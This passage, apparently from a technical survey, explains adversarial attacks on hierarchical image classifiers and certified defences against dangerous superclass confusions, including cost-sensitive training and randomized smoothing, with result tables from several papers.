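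A plain attack that switches off "bicycle" tends to leave "vehicle" on, so the check catches the attack. The consistent attack first adds the parents of "bicycle" to the labels it will switch off, unless another child, such as "car", keeps them on. It then runs PGD on this larger set, and the stronger version also penalises changes to all the remaining labels.

The next table gives results for ML-GCN, a classifier that learns relationships between labels. "Caught" is the share of successful attacks that a check of the whole tree detected, and "undetected" is the share of all attacked pictures on which the attack succeeded and passed the check.

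| Attack | PASCAL-VOC, caught | PASCAL-VOC, undetected | NUS-WIDE, caught | NUS-WIDE, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target label only | 71.9% | 28.1% | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Target label, all others held fixed | 94.9% | 5.1% | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| Consistent set of labels | 45.0% | 55.0% | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| Consistent set, all others held fixed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.6% |

The check works well unless the attacker knows about it, in which case it fails completely. On the other two classifiers in the paper, the strongest attack also escaped detection every time and succeeded on 93% to 99% of pictures. These rates cover only attacked pictures, so they don't measure how often the check would reject an unaltered one.

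The attacks tested switched off labels that were present rather than moving the image into a chosen superclass, which the same method could also do. None of the classifiers had adversarial training. A check might be more useful on a robust network, where meeting the extra conditions could push the perturbation over the budget.

Checking that the predicted label and superclass agree is useless for a bottom-up classifier. The classifier looks up the superclass from the label, so the two always agree, even when both are wrong.

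### Training against the dangerous confusions

The defences so far treat all wrong superclasses alike, but a defender may be concerned about only some of them. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a cost matrix in which the defender specifies the harm of each confusion. The entry $C_{yj}$ is the cost of an attacker turning label $y$ into label $j$, and it is 0 if the confusion is harmless. To guard against cats being classified as vehicles, the defender sets $C_{yj}$ to 1 for every cat label $y$ and vehicle label $j$.

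The method also provides a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can cause a given confusion. For each dangerous label $j$, it computes a number $J_{yj}(x)$ that is guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest lead the true label can have:

$$J_{yj}(x) \;\le\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big[g_y(x+\delta) - g_j(x+\delta)\big]$$

If $J_{yj}(x)$ is positive for every label $j$ in the chosen superclass, none of those labels can outscore the true label, so the classifier can't assign the image to that superclass.

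Finding the exact minimum is too hard for most networks, so the method simplifies each neuron. A typical neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which makes a bent line on a graph. The method allows any point in the triangle around that line. If a neuron's input can range from −1 to 1, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the method also allows outputs up to 0.5. This turns the search into a linear program, whose minimum is never higher than the true one but may be lower.

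The certificate is also stricter than the goal requires, because it compares the dangerous labels only with the true label. In the five-label example, sedan overtakes Persian after a change of 2, so the certificate can't guarantee safety beyond that point. But the classifier doesn't move the picture into "vehicles" until a change of 2.5, because Siamese outscores sedan until then.

Training adds a penalty for dangerous confusions that the certificate can't exclude:

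$$-\ln p_y \;+\; \alpha \ln\Big(1 + \sum_j C_{yj}\, e^{-J_{yj}(x)}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ balances ordinary accuracy against protection. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images for which Zhang and Evans couldn't rule out the confusion at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The comparison network was trained to resist all confusions equally.

| Confusion | Equal protection | Cost-sensitive training |
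|---|---|---|
| Any animal to any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| Any vehicle to any animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |
| Cat to airplane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| Frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog to anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |

The first two rows give guarantees against targeted superclass attacks. Within this budget, an attacker can get at most 7.42% of the animal pictures classified as vehicles, whatever their method or knowledge. Label errors on unaltered pictures also fell, from 31.80% to 26.65% for the network in the first row. Zhang and Evans argue that training for equal protection uses much of a network's capacity to prevent confusions that don't matter.

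However, the budget is only a quarter of the 8/255 used in the HAR tests, and the network has six layers. Zhang and Evans say the method is limited to toy models.

### Certificates for larger networks

Randomized smoothing gives weaker but more practical certificates. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can change each label's share of the copies by only a limited amount, so if the most common label leads by enough, the answer is guaranteed not to change. The method works with any network, but it has to run the network many times for each picture, and the guarantee holds only with high confidence because it relies on a sample.

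Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, published in its final form in 2025, adapted this approach to chosen confusions. Let $\sigma$ be the amount of noise, $p_A$ the winning label's share of the votes and $p_k$ the share of label $k$. If the dangerous labels are those in superclass $c$, the picture can't enter $c$ within an $\ell_2$ distance of

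$$r_c = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k \in S_c} p_k\big)\Big]$$

The standard certificate uses the runner-up among all labels rather than the label with the most votes in the target superclass $c$. Suppose "Persian cat" gets 70% of the votes, "Siamese cat" 20% and no vehicle more than 2%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard certificate covers perturbations up to 0.34, but the certificate against attacks targeting "vehicle" covers perturbations up to 0.64. The defender gets this larger guarantee without retraining the network.

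Xin and colleagues also train networks to enlarge the radius, giving the most weight to serious confusions. They concentrate on pictures whose radius is positive but below a threshold, rather than on pictures that are already safe. The table shows the share of pictures from a sensitive class with a guarantee beyond 0.5. The middle column is for existing methods that only give sensitive pictures more weight.

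| Dataset and dangerous labels | Best ordinary method | Best reweighted method | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one label | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, several labels | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, one label | 90.2% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, several labels | 79.2% | 83.0% | 86.3% |

Their definition gives a misclassified picture a radius of 0, so the CIFAR-10 network in the first row must label at least 92.4% of the sensitive class correctly, although its accuracy over all ten classes is only 67.3%. It may do this partly by assigning that label more readily, which would put more pictures from other classes in the sensitive class.

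Results on photographs of skin lesions were less encouraging. With missed cancers weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms, the new network had a guarantee for 34.4% of sensitive pictures, compared with 21.1% for the best ordinary method. But it recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions even without an attack.

Like the earlier certificates, these hold against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, as long as the perturbation stays within the radius. The formula allows the dangerous group to be a whole superclass, but in the tests on CIFAR-10 and the ten ImageNet classes it was one label, several labels or every label except the true one.

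*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses the hierarchy to give a guarantee about the superclass when the label itself is too uncertain. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel in an image. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and compares the results. If 50% of the copies label a pixel "car" and 40% "truck", neither label has a clear majority, and the usual method gives no answer. But 90% of the copies agree on "vehicle", which is enough to certify the superclass.

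The method first uses a small set of noisy copies of the image to choose a level of the hierarchy for each pixel. The closer the two most probable labels are in probability, the higher the level it chooses. It then tests whether the answer at that level wins more than a share $\tau$ of the votes on a new set of copies, because reusing the first set would invalidate the statistics. If the answer passes, it can't change under any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

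Anani and colleagues' method left fewer pixels unlabelled than the best earlier method on four scene datasets, and scored higher on a measure that gives less credit for "vehicle" than for "car". An attacker can't move a pixel certified as "vehicle" to any other superclass at the same level, so the guarantee covers every target the attacker might choose. It doesn't help when the prediction for a pixel switches between "car" and "building", because the method would have to use a label so general that it gave very little information.
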